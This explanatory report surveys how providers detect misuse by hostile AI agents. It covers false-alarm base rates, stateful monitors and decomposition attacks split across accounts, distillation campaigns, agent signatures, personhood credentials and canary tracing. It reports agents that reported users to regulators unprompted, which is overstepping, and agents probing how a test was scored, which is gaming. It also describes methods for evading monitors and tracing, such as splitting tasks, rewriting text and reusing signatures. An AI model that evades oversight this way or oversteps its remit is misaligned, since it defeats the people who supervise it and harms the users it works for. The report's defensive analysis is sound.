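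Taipale's stages could reduce these false alarms. Suppose the provider runs a second test on the million or so flagged sessions, with the same error rates as the first. The second test would still flag about 980 hostile sessions and 1,000 harmless ones, so about half of the remaining alerts would be real.

This works only if the two tests make different mistakes. A security researcher probing a client's network looks like an attacker on the first test and probably will on the second too. If one in ten of the first test's false alarms also triggered the second, 100,000 false alarms would remain and fewer than 1% of the alerts would be real. In *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, Erbacher (2022) calls for researchers to analyse false alarms as thoroughly as real detections, which could help a defender find a second test that makes different mistakes.

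Anthropic has published error rates for one real system, a filter meant to stop people from tricking its models into helping with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. In February 2025, it reported that the filter had cut the success rate of such attempts from 86% to 4.4% in tests, but also refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary requests. In January 2026, it described a two-stage version that wrongly refused 0.05% of requests. With one request per session, that would still mean 500,000 mistaken refusals in a billion sessions. Those mistakes are tolerable because the user can rephrase the question and no reviewer has to read it, but the same error rate would be unacceptable if every alert led to an investigation.

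### What experts look for

The rates in these examples depend on hostile sessions looking different from harmless ones. Bollinger and colleagues asked three specialists, two in cybersecurity and one in AI safety, how they would expect an AI acting by itself to differ from a person using AI for an attack.

The specialists distrusted timing partly because attackers have for years added random delays to hide their software's regular rhythm. They also saw almost no difference between human and AI attackers in single decisions, such as how to respond to a blocked connection. Differences might appear over a whole operation. For example, human criminals often buy stolen passwords from one another, while an AI could do everything itself and leave no trace on criminal marketplaces.

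All three preferred to judge an AI by what it produced. One explained that a person hiding malicious code might disguise a single function and a few names, whereas an AI might disguise the entire program because it can do the extra work easily.

The Hugging Face break-in came a few weeks after the study and fits another of the study's signs, great skill applied to a trivial goal. But Hugging Face's logs showed only the skill. OpenAI's transcripts were needed to show that the agents were mainly trying to find out how a test was marked. Excessive thoroughness is weak evidence for a different reason, which is that many ordinary AI assistants also do more than their users asked. As more people use such assistants for their work, excessive thoroughness will increasingly indicate that an AI was involved without showing that anything was wrong.

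The study's interviewees disagreed about anomaly detection, which means learning what is normal and flagging everything else. The AI safety specialist thought it was the best available way to find new threats. But the security engineer who had tried it and failed said signatures written by people who knew a particular attack had done better.

Both views fit Axelsson's description of signature detection and anomaly detection. Signature detection recognises known attacks efficiently but misses new ones. Anomaly detection can catch a new attack, but an intruder may gradually train it to accept hostile behaviour as normal. If defenders can run an AI in advance, they can record its attacks before anyone is harmed, which favours signatures.

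Nobody has tested the specialists' opinions on a large set of real cases. One specialist pointed out that security teams don't usually record whether an attack involved AI, because knowing this doesn't help them stop it.

### What monitoring has found

The Loss of Control Observatory, a British project, has studied AI behavior on a larger scale. It collects conversations with AI systems that users have posted on X and looks for signs of scheming, such as a system lying to its user or getting around a safeguard. Its researchers examined more than 183,000 transcripts and identified 698 incidents between October 2025 and March 2026. The monthly number rose 4.9-fold over that period. According to Eastern Eye, the Observatory recorded more than 300 incidents in July 2026, almost twice as many as in June.

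These results show that people can identify worrying behaviour from its content without knowing which account or copy produced it. They don't show how common the behaviour is. The 698 incidents amount to about one in 263 transcripts, but people are more likely to post a conversation if something odd happened in it, and most conversations never appear on X. Some of the increase could come from more people using AI agents or posting about them.

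The method depends on a user noticing the problem and deciding to share it. An AI running on a hijacked server would have no such user, so the Observatory is better suited to warning that models are starting to behave badly than to catching an adversary that has already escaped.

AI companies can examine conversations that users never post publicly. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that attackers it believed worked for the Chinese state had used Claude to try to hack about 30 organisations, and had broken into a few of them. The attackers had told Claude that it was doing defensive tests for a security company. Anthropic's staff noticed suspicious activity in mid-September and spent ten days investigating, closing accounts as they identified them.

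In this case, the company's monitoring probably limited the damage but did not prevent all of it. The monitoring also relied on accounts, because the staff used the hostile content to decide which accounts to investigate and then used those accounts to map the campaign.

In such reports, companies describe the campaigns they caught but seldom say how many they missed or how many innocent customers they investigated, so outsiders can't calculate either of the error rates that the billion-session example depends on. OpenAI's claim that its current monitor would have given more than a day's warning of the July break-in has the same limitation, since an early alert is much less useful if it arrives among thousands of false ones.

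### What inspection costs everyone else

In the billion-session example, the provider inspects 999,999,000 harmless sessions to find 1,000 hostile ones. Most users would never notice, but if each session has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, someone with 1,000 sessions a year has a 63% chance of setting off at least one (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰).

The same people would set off alarms repeatedly. A nurse may ask about lethal doses, and a journalist may ask how a terrorist group recruits. Hugging Face's investigators had this problem in July, when commercial AI models refused to help them.

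Harper (2007) told the Senate that searching for patterns of terrorism requires huge amounts of data about Americans' purchases, travel and communications, and exposes people to investigation for lawful behaviour. A blog post from a law school centre (Stanford CIS, 2006) went further, arguing that data mining involved no trade-off between privacy and security because it took away privacy without making anyone safer. That conclusion follows only if the searches find nothing useful, which is less certain for AI misuse than it was for terrorism. Jonas and Harper also point out that a large store of personal information attracts thieves and dishonest insiders.

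Taipale thought careful design could reduce these harms. An agency could hide names until a case had passed several tests, require approval before each more intrusive step, and keep tamper-proof records of who had looked at what. Under such a system, a false alarm at the first stage would usually mean a second program read the session. Whether people would accept this probably depends on how much they trust the organisation running it.

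The number of people available to read the material used to limit inspection, but AI is removing that limit. Banks already use automated systems to report suspicious transactions, and social media companies use them to look for signs that a user may be suicidal. An AI agent can also open a user's files, interpret them and send messages.

Jeong, Pham and colleagues (2026) tested how readily agents would report the people they worked for in *AI Snitches Get Glitches*. They wrote 330 fictional scenarios set in companies, schools and police forces. In each, an agent had access to ten documents and a contact list that included managers, regulators and journalists. Some documents revealed serious dangers to the public, while others concerned private matters such as a job search or a person's political beliefs.

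Six of the ten models reported users to somebody without explicit instructions. Several models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, did so at rates ranging from at least 3% to 30%. After the researchers revised the agents' instructions a few times, almost all the models carried out extensive surveillance in more than 75% of cases. In a separate demonstration, the researchers set up a commercial assistant to help a fictional doctoral student organise their work. The assistant found a job offer among the student's files and told the student's supervisor about it, because its hidden instructions mentioned "career growth opportunities".

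The scenarios were invented, and Jeong and colleagues know of no confirmed case of such surveillance outside the laboratory. But the demonstration took little effort, and an organisation that installs an agent to look for dangerous behaviour could easily have it look for merely inconvenient behaviour too. Sometimes Gemini 3.1 Pro inferred that an employer was secretly monitoring its staff and reported the employer for misconduct, in several cases by emailing outside regulators.

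Inspection by inference providers also burdens the customers who use their services openly, while missing an AI that runs its own model. The companies that such an AI attacks can still inspect the traffic that reaches their own systems, and they need to inspect only that traffic.

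## Does content screening still work when a task is split across many accounts?

Screening every request can still miss a crime if no single request reveals enough of it. Suppose Anton Velk wants to trick a manufacturer into paying a false invoice. His AI agents ask a commercial model for ten things, each of which an honest accounts clerk might request, including a list of the manufacturer's suppliers, a translation of a delivery note, an invoice template and a polite payment reminder.

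### One job in ten parts

Suppose that one customer in a million is preparing such a fraud, and that each of the ten requests is four times as common among fraudsters as among honest customers. A single request raises the odds from one in a million to four in a million, which doesn't justify any action. If the requests are independent pieces of evidence, each one multiplies the odds by four again, so after *k* requests from one account the odds are

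4^*k* : 1,000,000

Ten requests multiply the odds that the account is hostile by 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, which makes it about as likely to be hostile as not. If Velk's agents spread the same ten requests over several accounts, the evidence against each account is much weaker.

| Accounts used | Requests per account | Odds that one of these accounts is hostile |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | About 1 to 1 |
| 2 | 5 | About 1 to 1,000 |
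| 5 | 2 | About 1 to 60,000 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 to 250,000 |

Real requests aren't independent, so suspicion would build up more slowly than this. A clerk who wants an invoice template, for example, may well want a payment reminder too. But the provider receives the same ten requests in every row of the table. Splitting them across accounts hides the fact that they belong together, and Douceur's result implies that the provider can't reliably work this out from sign-ups and messages alone.

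The hackers who used Claude against about 30 organisations in 2025 split the operation into small, innocent-looking tasks. Anthropic identified the campaign by combining evidence from separate sessions, according to *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026).

### What a monitor remembers

A stateless monitor evaluates each request by itself, while a stateful monitor stores earlier requests and evaluates the new one together with them. The stateful monitor needs a key, which is whatever it uses to select those earlier requests.

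| Key | What the monitor puts together | Strangers it may put together by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Everything in one exchange | Few |
| Account | All of a customer's conversations | Colleagues who share a log-in, or a reseller's clients |
| Payment card or internet address | Several accounts | Everyone in an office or university |
| Content | Similar requests from any account | Anyone with the same question |

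Stateful detection works fairly well when it links requests by conversation. In 2025, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues published a collection of harmful agent tasks, each divided into between three and thirteen harmless-looking requests. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, used an AI model to simulate these conversations, including the agent's actions, and tested 17 monitor set-ups on them. Monitors that judged what the agent was doing had an AUC of 0.95, meaning that a randomly chosen harmful conversation received a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen harmless one 95% of the time.

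The monitors were much worse at timing their alarms. Pramod and colleagues counted an alarm as timely only if it came after the agent's first harmful commitment and before the agent completed its goal. An earlier alarm interrupts someone whose agent has done nothing wrong, and a later one can't undo a data theft. In a typical conversation the window for a timely alarm was ten messages long, and every monitor often missed it.

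Giving a monitor more history isn't enough by itself, either. Pramod and colleagues cite an experiment in which an agent spread a hidden task over several changes to a program. Monitors that only received more of the history missed the task, while one that kept a running record of suspicious signs caught it.

### When the parts come from different accounts

Each of those conversations had one user, so the monitors didn't have to identify which requests belonged together. When Brown and colleagues tested an ordinary monitor on hacking exercises, it caught nearly every exercise that an attacker had split up within one conversation, but only about a fifth of those split across accounts.

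The attackers' open-weight model could solve none of the hardest exercises alone, but it solved 37% to 40% of them when it could pass parts of the work to a stronger commercial model, which never received the whole task.

Brown and colleagues built a defensive monitor that groups requests by content, whichever account they come from. An ordinary monitor first gives each request a suspicion score. Software then converts the text into a list of numbers, with similar texts getting similar numbers, and uses these to group the request with the most similar earlier ones. Once a group has enough moderately suspicious requests, another AI model reads the most suspicious ones together and decides whether they are parts of one attack. About 99% of requests never reach this stage, so most users notice no delay.

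| Harmless conversations per attack conversation | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Ordinary | 75% | 2.7% |
| 10 | With shared memory | 81% to 87% | 2.4% to 3.1% |
| 100 | Ordinary | 55% | 1.5% |
| 100 | With shared memory | 66% | 1.5% |

The shared memory helps, but both monitors do worse when there is more harmless traffic to search. At a large provider, where hostile conversations may be far rarer than one in a hundred, even a false-alarm rate of 1.5% would be much too high. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that their monitor doesn't solve the problem.

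They also had six people with full knowledge of how the monitor worked attack it for two months. To the team's surprise, the monitor caught many ordinary attempts to trick a model into misbehaving, because people who find a promising trick tend to try variations of it from one account after another.

### Honest customers who want the same thing

Linking by content becomes harder when many honest people ask for the same things as the attacker. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, worked out how much harder. (This is a different group from the Sun and colleagues who studied chatbots' writing.)

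They compare a case where three strangers who never meet each ask for one part of a harmful program with a case where a single attacker requests all three parts through separate accounts and combines the answers at home. The provider receives identical requests at identical times in both cases, so any rule based on its own records must treat them alike.

The provider can still stop the attacker by refusing one necessary part to everybody. Suppose that 50 honest customers want the rarest part. Refusing it every time stops the attack and turns away all 50. If the provider is willing to turn away only five on average, it can refuse the part to everybody one time in ten, which stops the attack one time in ten. For a single task, the attacker's lowest possible chance of success is

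max(0, 1 − *B*/*D*)

where *D* is the number of honest requests for the rarest part and *B* is the number that the provider will refuse. With *B* at 5 and *D* at 50, it is 90%. Sun and colleagues prove that no monitor can do better if the attacker tries each part once and nothing about the accounts distinguishes the attacker from honest customers.

Screening works better when the honest requests come from accounts the provider already knows and the attacker's come from new ones. The provider can then refuse the new accounts, much as Friedman and Resnick's players made newcomers accept worse treatment at first. In the data that Sun and colleagues used, this stopped every attack while refusing only 0.8% of the honest requests for the same parts. When the honest customers were also new, stopping every attack meant refusing 17.5% of those requests.

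This advantage shrinks if the attacker can try again after a refusal. When screening could refuse no more than 1% of honest requests, the attacker's chance of success in the favourable case was 0% with one attempt per part, 37% with two and 92% with sixteen.

Sun and colleagues then tested ten policies, including one with no defence. They used 91 programming tasks that AI services refuse when somebody asks for the whole task. The tasks needed 365 parts in total, and the team collected 11,393 honest requests for those parts. A policy could refuse at most 1% of the honest requests and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. In the main test, the best realistic monitor within both limits let 97.6% of attacks through.

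One policy had the unfair advantage of being given the exact part each request would supply. With a separate record for each account, it missed every attack that used fresh accounts. With one record for all customers, it stopped every attack but refused 22% of the honest requests. A hypothetical monitor that was also told who would combine the answers stopped every attack and refused no honest requests. Understanding the requests better therefore can't make up for not knowing who will combine the answers.

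Sun and colleagues' results look much worse for content linking than those of Brown and colleagues. When Sun and colleagues tried a version of the other team's monitor at a setting within their limits, it blocked nothing. Much of the difference probably comes from the harmless traffic. Brown and colleagues hid their attacks among ordinary programming and web-browsing conversations, where pieces of a hacking exercise are fairly unusual, while Sun and colleagues made sure that honest customers also asked for every piece.

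Both teams used artificial traffic, and no public data show how many real customers ask for the parts of a real attack. Velk's invoice fraud is closer to the pessimistic case, since thousands of clerks ask for payment reminders. An attack that needs an obscure technique might be closer to the optimistic one.

### The accounts that copied Claude

Anthropic has reported the largest known cases of one operation split across many accounts. They involve distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers. Companies often do this with their own models, but Anthropic forbids competitors from doing it with Claude.

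Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accuses three Chinese companies of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Many of the requests looked harmless, such as one asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full. Tens of thousands of variations on that request, sent from hundreds of accounts, revealed the operation.

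The accounts were linked mostly by ordinary identifiers. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent similar traffic at coordinated times. Anthropic connected each campaign to a company partly through internet addresses, technical details attached to the requests, and the servers involved. In Moonshot's case, some of these details matched the public profiles of senior staff. Other companies in the industry had seen the same behaviour on their own platforms, which confirmed some of the findings.

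The accused companies, however, used commercial resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying with requests from unrelated customers. Linking accounts by infrastructure and treating the whole network as one actor would have implicated those customers too.

News reports give figures from Anthropic's later disclosures. In June, eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (2026) described a letter from Anthropic to two US senators. The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) gives the September figures for Alibaba, and The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* gives those for Moonshot.

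| Disclosed in 2026 | Accused company | Period | Accounts | Exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | MiniMax, Moonshot, DeepSeek | Not stated | About 24,000 | Over 16 million |
| June | Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June | Almost 25,000 | Over 28.8 million |
| September | Alibaba | May to July | More than 3,500 | Over 151 million |
| September | Moonshot | May to July | 5,380 | Over 23 million |

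The two periods for Alibaba overlap, so their figures shouldn't be added together. Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) reports that the September accounts all used one fixed prompt to extract Claude's reasoning, and that Anthropic relied on this shared content to attribute the activity to a single effort.

These are one company's accusations against its competitors, and the company also uses them in its February post to argue for limits on chip exports to China. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax did not answer CNBC's requests for comment, according to Adevărul's *Mii de conturi false, folosite pentru accesarea modelelor Anthropic*. Exame reports that the FBI, the NSA and the US cybersecurity agency CISA made similar accusations against six Chinese companies in a warning on 8 September.

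Even if every figure is right, accounts used to copy a model are unusually easy to link, because copying takes an enormous number of answers, while Velk's fraud takes ten requests in total. The February accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each, and the September Alibaba accounts about 43,000. The September operation would have needed some three million accounts to keep each one to 50 exchanges.

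### How DNA companies check both the buyer and the order

Companies that make DNA to order face a similar problem, and many screen both the customer and the sequence. To screen customers, they check that the buyer is who they claim to be, works for a real institution and has a plausible use for the material. This can stop a suspicious buyer even if no database lists the ordered sequence as dangerous. It fails if the buyer has stolen a scientist's identity or is a trusted scientist with bad intentions.

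The sequence check compares the order with the genetic sequences of known dangerous organisms and toxins. It gives the same result for a famous professor and an invented company, so opening a new account doesn't help the buyer pass. But vaccine researchers have good reasons to order parts of dangerous viruses, so a match usually leads the company to ask more questions about the customer. The customer's identity then largely decides whether the company fills the order.

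Splitting an order among companies weakens both checks. Each company sees only its own piece, which may look harmless or be something many laboratories buy. Companies also keep their order records private, because they can reveal a client's unpublished research. In a test made public in 2024, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, with the FBI's approval, ordered pieces of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 companies, and 36 delivered. The test didn't measure the effect of splitting alone, because the researchers disguised their orders in other ways too. Turning such pieces into a working virus would take considerable laboratory skill.

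AI has also made the sequence check harder. In a study published in *Science* in October 2025, a team led by Bruce Wittmann and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft used publicly available AI tools to produce tens of thousands of variants of 72 potentially dangerous proteins. The variants might still work in the same way as the originals. Screening software recognised the natural proteins well but could not reliably detect the redesigned ones.

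The team warned the software's developers before publishing, and several updated their products. The updated tools flagged on average about 97% of the variants judged most likely to work. The team ran the study on computers and did not make the proteins to test whether they worked. An independent organisation now vets readers before they can see the study's most sensitive data.

Few countries legally require DNA companies to screen. Under a 2024 White House framework, federally funded researchers in the United States were to buy only from companies that check both orders and customers. A May 2025 executive order called for a revision within 90 days, but none was issued by then. Britain issued voluntary guidance in 2024. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would make screening compulsory in the European Union. Where screening is voluntary or depends on who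 funds the buyer, someone with private money can look for a company that doesn't screen.

### Putting the records together

The obvious response is for companies to compare their records. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed a way for DNA companies to share data about fraudulent or malicious customers. Anthropic says it passes technical indicators of distillation to other AI developers, cloud companies and the authorities. It also hoped its *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) would help other developers recognise similar patterns on their own platforms.

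For this to work, companies must record the same traits in the same form, which police forces failed to do with Bertillon's body measurements. They also need legal permission to share information about customers, and they must share it before the task is finished. Nearly all of them must take part, or an attacker can take one of the requests to a company that doesn't. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that some failures arise between organisations, where no single organisation's controls can reach them.

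Companies can share a stolen card number or the address of a known fraudulent server without affecting many honest people. But none of Velk's ten requests is suspicious enough for a company to report, so the companies would have to pool everybody's requests to find his fraud. The policy that kept one record for all customers had, in effect, pooled every request and interpreted each one correctly, and it still refused 22% of honest requests for the same parts. An AI adversary could also do some of the work on its own open-weight model, and no company would have a record of those parts.

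Accounts can be linked by content without any agreement between companies, but only if the parts of the task share something rare. A fixed prompt repeated millions of times is enough. A recognisable model fingerprint might help, but a popular model's fingerprint would also match many innocent users. These links are often uncertain, so they are better suited to deciding which accounts to slow down or question than which to close.

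### Controlling the step that cannot be divided

A defender doesn't need to link the requests if the task ends in a step that someone can inspect as a whole. Velk's agents can use any number of accounts to prepare the false invoice, but the fraud still requires the manufacturer to send money to a bank account that its real supplier has never used. A clerk who calls the supplier on a number already on file can stop the fraud without knowing that AI was involved.

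Content screening can catch a split task only if one step can't be split, someone is in a position to check that step, and they have enough time to do so. Moving money isn't always such a step. Criminals divide cash deposits to stay below the amount that banks must report, and the United States has made such splitting a crime in itself. To notice it, a bank has to add up each customer's deposits, so it still needs to know who the customer is.

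AI companies may instead be able to control what leaves their systems. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) reports early evidence that new methods have cut the amount of data harvested from Claude by around 90% to 99%. The methods mainly protect Claude's written reasoning, which is more valuable than its final answers for training another model. According to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*, the methods limit how reasoning data can move between accounts and use a two-stage classifier that wrongly flags fewer than 0.1% of requests. Anthropic also bans persistent abusers or caps their usage, and charges them for blocked requests.

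Protecting the reasoning makes each account less useful to a copier, even if Anthropic never links it to the others. But the estimate is the company's own, and it is hard to measure how much data undetected accounts are still collecting. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told CNBC that stopping the practice completely is very hard but that slowing it is still worth the effort.

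The same approach is harder to apply to advice or computer code, because the user can combine ordinary answers on a private machine. A provider could let an agent use sensitive code only inside an environment the provider controls, where the provider would see the parts being joined. Sun and colleagues list such restrictions among the possible ways around their result. These restrictions would inconvenience many honest programmers, who need to use their code elsewhere.

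In hacking, the last step happens on the victim's systems, where the attacker has to use a password, change a setting or copy a file. A company that requires a second person to approve large data exports can block that step however many accounts helped prepare it. A small firm with no second person to approve exports would have to rely on the providers, each of which may have seen only one harmless part of the task.

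## Would identities for AI agents expose the agents that have none?

Velk's ten requests look harmless until somebody knows they are connected. Several proposals would make such connections easier to find by giving AI agents the identity anchors they lack. Agents would carry signed identifiers, people would carry proof that they are human, and investigators could trace an agent to the account behind it. If honest agents identified themselves, agents that didn't might also stand out.

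### An identifier for each instance

In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) propose an ID for each instance of a model. It would hold a unique string and a set of attributes, such as the company running the instance, its safety test results and any earlier incidents. They compare it to an aircraft's tail number, which people can use to look up its maintenance and incident records. An ordinary account is less useful for tracing an instance's record because it covers everything one customer runs and other services don't recognize it.

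The most useful attribute for an investigator would be a link between instances. In one scenario, a user's agent starts several others, perhaps at different AI companies, and has them make scam phone calls. Each one gives the phone company its ID, which includes the ID of the agent that started it. When victims complain, the police follow these links back to the first agent and its user.

If Velk's agents carried such IDs, a provider could link his ten requests even if they came from ten accounts. Monitors of split tasks lack this ability. But the links exist only if the companies running the agents record them, and Chan and colleagues acknowledge that users could probably avoid them.

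### How an agent signs a request

The most developed scheme is Web Bot Auth, a standard that a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) is still drafting and may change. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) sets out the September version. Meunier works for Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, and Major works for Google.

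It uses pairs of cryptographic keys, as some agents did on the July message board. An agent's operator publishes one key at a web address and keeps the other secret. With each request, the agent sends that address and a signature made with the secret key. The website fetches the published key and uses it to check the signature. From then on, the website can recognise the agent by the address and allow, slow down or block its requests. The operator can change its keys without losing its reputation, because the address stays the same.

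A valid signature proves only that somebody with a key published at that address signed the request. Meunier and Major point out that it doesn't show who operates the agent or whether the agent is harmless. An operator can abandon one address and set up another, and the draft isn't designed to prevent this, since it is meant for honest agents that want websites to recognise them. IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026) would add a card stating an agent's identity, purpose and expected number of requests, but the operator would supply this information.

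An AI adversary could therefore sign its requests too, using a newly registered address. Website operators would have to be wary of new addresses, much as the established players in Friedman and Resnick's game were wary of newcomers.

Another weakness is that keys can be stolen. The operator can stop publishing a stolen key, but a website will keep accepting it until the site next refreshes its copy of the list. An attacker may not need the key, because a signature in its minimal form covers only the name of the website. Anyone who sees one can reuse it for other requests to the same site until it expires. The draft recommends a limit of 24 hours, and an agent can choose to cover more of the request. In October 2025, Christopher Patton of Cloudflare told another IETF group that he and a colleague were concerned that the method might not be secure enough for this use, and he suggested tying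 each signature to the connection that carries it (Patton, 2025).

### 414,210 visits under a false name

Many agents currently identify themselves by stating a name, which anyone can copy. Help Net Security reports that in one week of October 2026 an online marketplace received 414,210 visits under the name of a widely used consumer AI agent. Every visit went to the sign-in page and returned an error. Attackers were using the name while trying stolen usernames and passwords. The figures come from Cequence, which sells bot protection and also described the disguised agent at the phone carrier. It counted about one and a half times as many of these false visits as genuine agent visits across five industries that week.

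Signatures would work well against this trick. If the real agent signed all its requests, the marketplace could reject every unsigned visit under its name, and the attackers would have to steal a key to continue. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) proposes that agents state who they are, whom they represent and what they intend to do, but without signatures an impostor could copy those statements as easily as a name.

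But attackers who can't use a false name can stop giving one. Zohaib Ahmed, whose company Resemble AI sells detection tools, divides agents into three groups in an interview with Help Net Security. Declared agents identify themselves, for example with a signature. Undeclared agents don't identify themselves, but they don't hide the usual traces of automated browsing. Disguised agents change those traces to look like ordinary visitors, and he says detection tools that rely on such traces almost always miss these agents.

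Signatures make the declared group more trustworthy but don't reveal who is in the other two. A missing signature also isn't good evidence of bad intentions. The agent at the phone carrier was disguised as a desktop browser, but its visits appeared to be harmless. The attackers at the marketplace visited only the sign-in page, so a defender could have caught them from that pattern without checking any identity.

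### Would unsigned agents stand out?

Suppose a website receives a million automated requests, 1,000 of them hostile, and none of the hostile requests is signed. Cloudflare estimated in June 2026 that automated systems made 57.4% of requests for web content and people made 42.6%, according to PPC Land. At that ratio, the site would also receive about 742,000 requests from people, none of them signed.

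| Honest automated requests that are signed | Hostile share of unsigned requests, if the site can exclude people | Hostile share of unsigned requests, if it can't |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 0.06% |
| 90% | 1% | 0.12% |
| 99% | 9% | 0.13% |
| All | 100% | 0.13% |

If the site can tell agents from people, unsigned agents stand out only when nearly all honest agents sign. When 90% of honest agents sign, 99 out of 100 unsigned agents are still harmless. If the site can't tell agents from people, signing barely helps even when every honest agent does it, because a hostile agent can pass as a person.

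Adoption is a long way from those levels. Meunier and Major say that most web requests carry no signature and that a site can't infer anything about a sender from a missing signature. Chan and colleagues hope that pressure from large companies could change this. They point to HTTPS, which encrypts web pages and confirms which site they come from. It became the norm without a central authority enforcing it, partly because browsers warned people about sites that didn't use it. However, *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) warns that extending IDs from AI agents to all software might be infeasible. Ordinary programs would then remain another large group without IDs.

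Websites would also have to refuse unsigned visitors, and a shop that turned away every unsigned agent could lose customers who had sent one to buy something. Fortune (2026) cites a report by HUMAN Security, a company that sells bot protection, in which traffic from agents that click links and fill in forms grew by 7,851% in a year. Bandara and colleagues argue that an agent acting for a person should have the same access as that person, and that sites should limit how often it visits instead of blocking it.

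Chan and colleagues also advise against excluding agents without IDs. They would let sites slow such agents down, and would consider requiring IDs for actions with serious consequences, such as making large payments or contacting people. Requiring IDs only for such actions seems more practical than demanding a signature for every page. In another sample from Cequence, 85% of agent visits involved only reading pages or comparing products. A site could ask agents for identification only when they try to pay or change an account. But an AI that only gathered information would then pass unnoticed.

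### Proving that a user is a person

To stop agents from passing as human, a site could ask people to show that they are human. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig et al., 2024) proposes a way for people to do this without revealing who they are.

An issuer, such as a tax office, would give each person one digital credential. To get it, the person would have to do something that AI can't do online, such as appearing in person or showing a physical document. The person's phone or computer would then use a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical method of proving a statement without revealing anything else. The proof would show that a website's visitor had a valid credential, but not which one.

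Each site would also receive a pseudonym for the visitor that stayed the same on that site and differed on every other. A site that banned somebody could therefore stop them from opening a second account with the same credential. Neither the issuer nor the websites could follow a person from one site to another, even if they combined their records. These pseudonyms are much like the permanent ones that Friedman and Resnick preferred.

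Such a limit would make disposable accounts much scarcer. The group of agents that used 58,400 accounts a year could verify them with American phone numbers for about $15,000. If all the accounts were on one service that allowed one account per credential, the group would need credentials from 58,400 people. At an invented price of $20 each, these would cost $1,168,000. Adler and colleagues want several issuers, so that no single organisation controls access to the internet. With five issuers, each person could open five accounts, and the group would need 11,680 people.

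An AI could get around identity checks by borrowing a person's credential. Adler and colleagues accept that a person could open a verified account and hand it to an AI. They expect that if a service allowed unlimited accounts per credential, "authentication farms" would appear, where people pass the check on behalf of bots. Bot operators already pay people a fraction of a cent to solve the puzzles that websites use to keep bots out. Adler and colleagues propose limiting the number of accounts per credential and making holders renew or confirm their credentials regularly. An AI with one borrowed credential could still deceive people, but it couldn't use that credential to pose as a large number of different people.

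The limit therefore works against adversaries that need many accounts, such as those running propaganda campaigns, but does little against an intruder that needs only one.

An agent can also borrow a person's credentials legitimately. Adler and colleagues want people to be able to use their credentials to vouch for AI assistants, so a valid credential wouldn't always mean that a person was at the keyboard. According to Ahmed, agents that employees set up for themselves already use the employees' own credentials, so in most logs the agents' activity looks like the employees' own.

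### Tracing an agent to its owner

An investigator can also try to identify an agent after it has done something wrong, even if it carries no label. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that works for AI models hosted by an inference provider such as OpenAI.

Suppose one of Velk's agents writes to the manufacturer, pretending to be its supplier. A clerk becomes suspicious and calls the police, who ask her to include an invented delivery number in her reply. To write an answer, the agent has to send her message to its model, so the number appears in the model vendor's records. The police give the number and the time to the main vendors, and each one searches the sessions active within a few minutes of that time. The vendor that finds the number also finds the customer's account. Chocron and colleagues call such planted content a canary.

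The stolen credentials that connected OpenAI to the Hugging Face break-in in July happened to work like a canary token. With an agreed procedure, Hugging Face could have sent a few distinctive strings to the major AI companies as soon as it noticed the intruder.

In tests by Chocron and colleagues, searching for exact codes found every code that reached the model. A code can get lost if the agent's software summarises what it reads, and an operator trying to avoid detection can have the text rewritten before it reaches the model. To detect such operators, the investigator instead plants several ordinary features, such as a particular tone, topic or page layout. The agent may need these features to do its job, so removing them can make it less effective.

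No single feature identifies a session, because many people write angry messages about late deliveries. The investigator picks a secret combination of features at random from a longer list, and the vendor looks for sessions that contain most of them. The table shows results with five planted features. The vendor had to find three of them in conversations and four in the other tests.

| What the agent was doing | Marked sessions found | Found after general rewriting | Found after rewriting aimed at the listed features | Unmarked sessions wrongly matched |
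|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading web pages | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Holding conversations | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Solving hacking exercises | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

An operator who knew the list but not the secret combination could defeat the method in most conversations through targeted rewriting. In separate tests on hacking exercises, however, such rewriting reduced the agent's success rate from 39% to 17% with six planted features, and from 31% to 9% with seven. An operator could also refuse to let the agent read anything that contained enough of the listed features, but in one test this meant discarding 84% of ordinary conversations.

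The wrong matches are a bigger problem at a large vendor. If 100,000 conversations were active during the search, a rate of 1.5% would wrongly match about 1,500 of them. At a stricter setting, which required six of the nine features, the method found 79% of marked conversations and wrongly matched 0.2% of the others, which would still be about 200 conversations.

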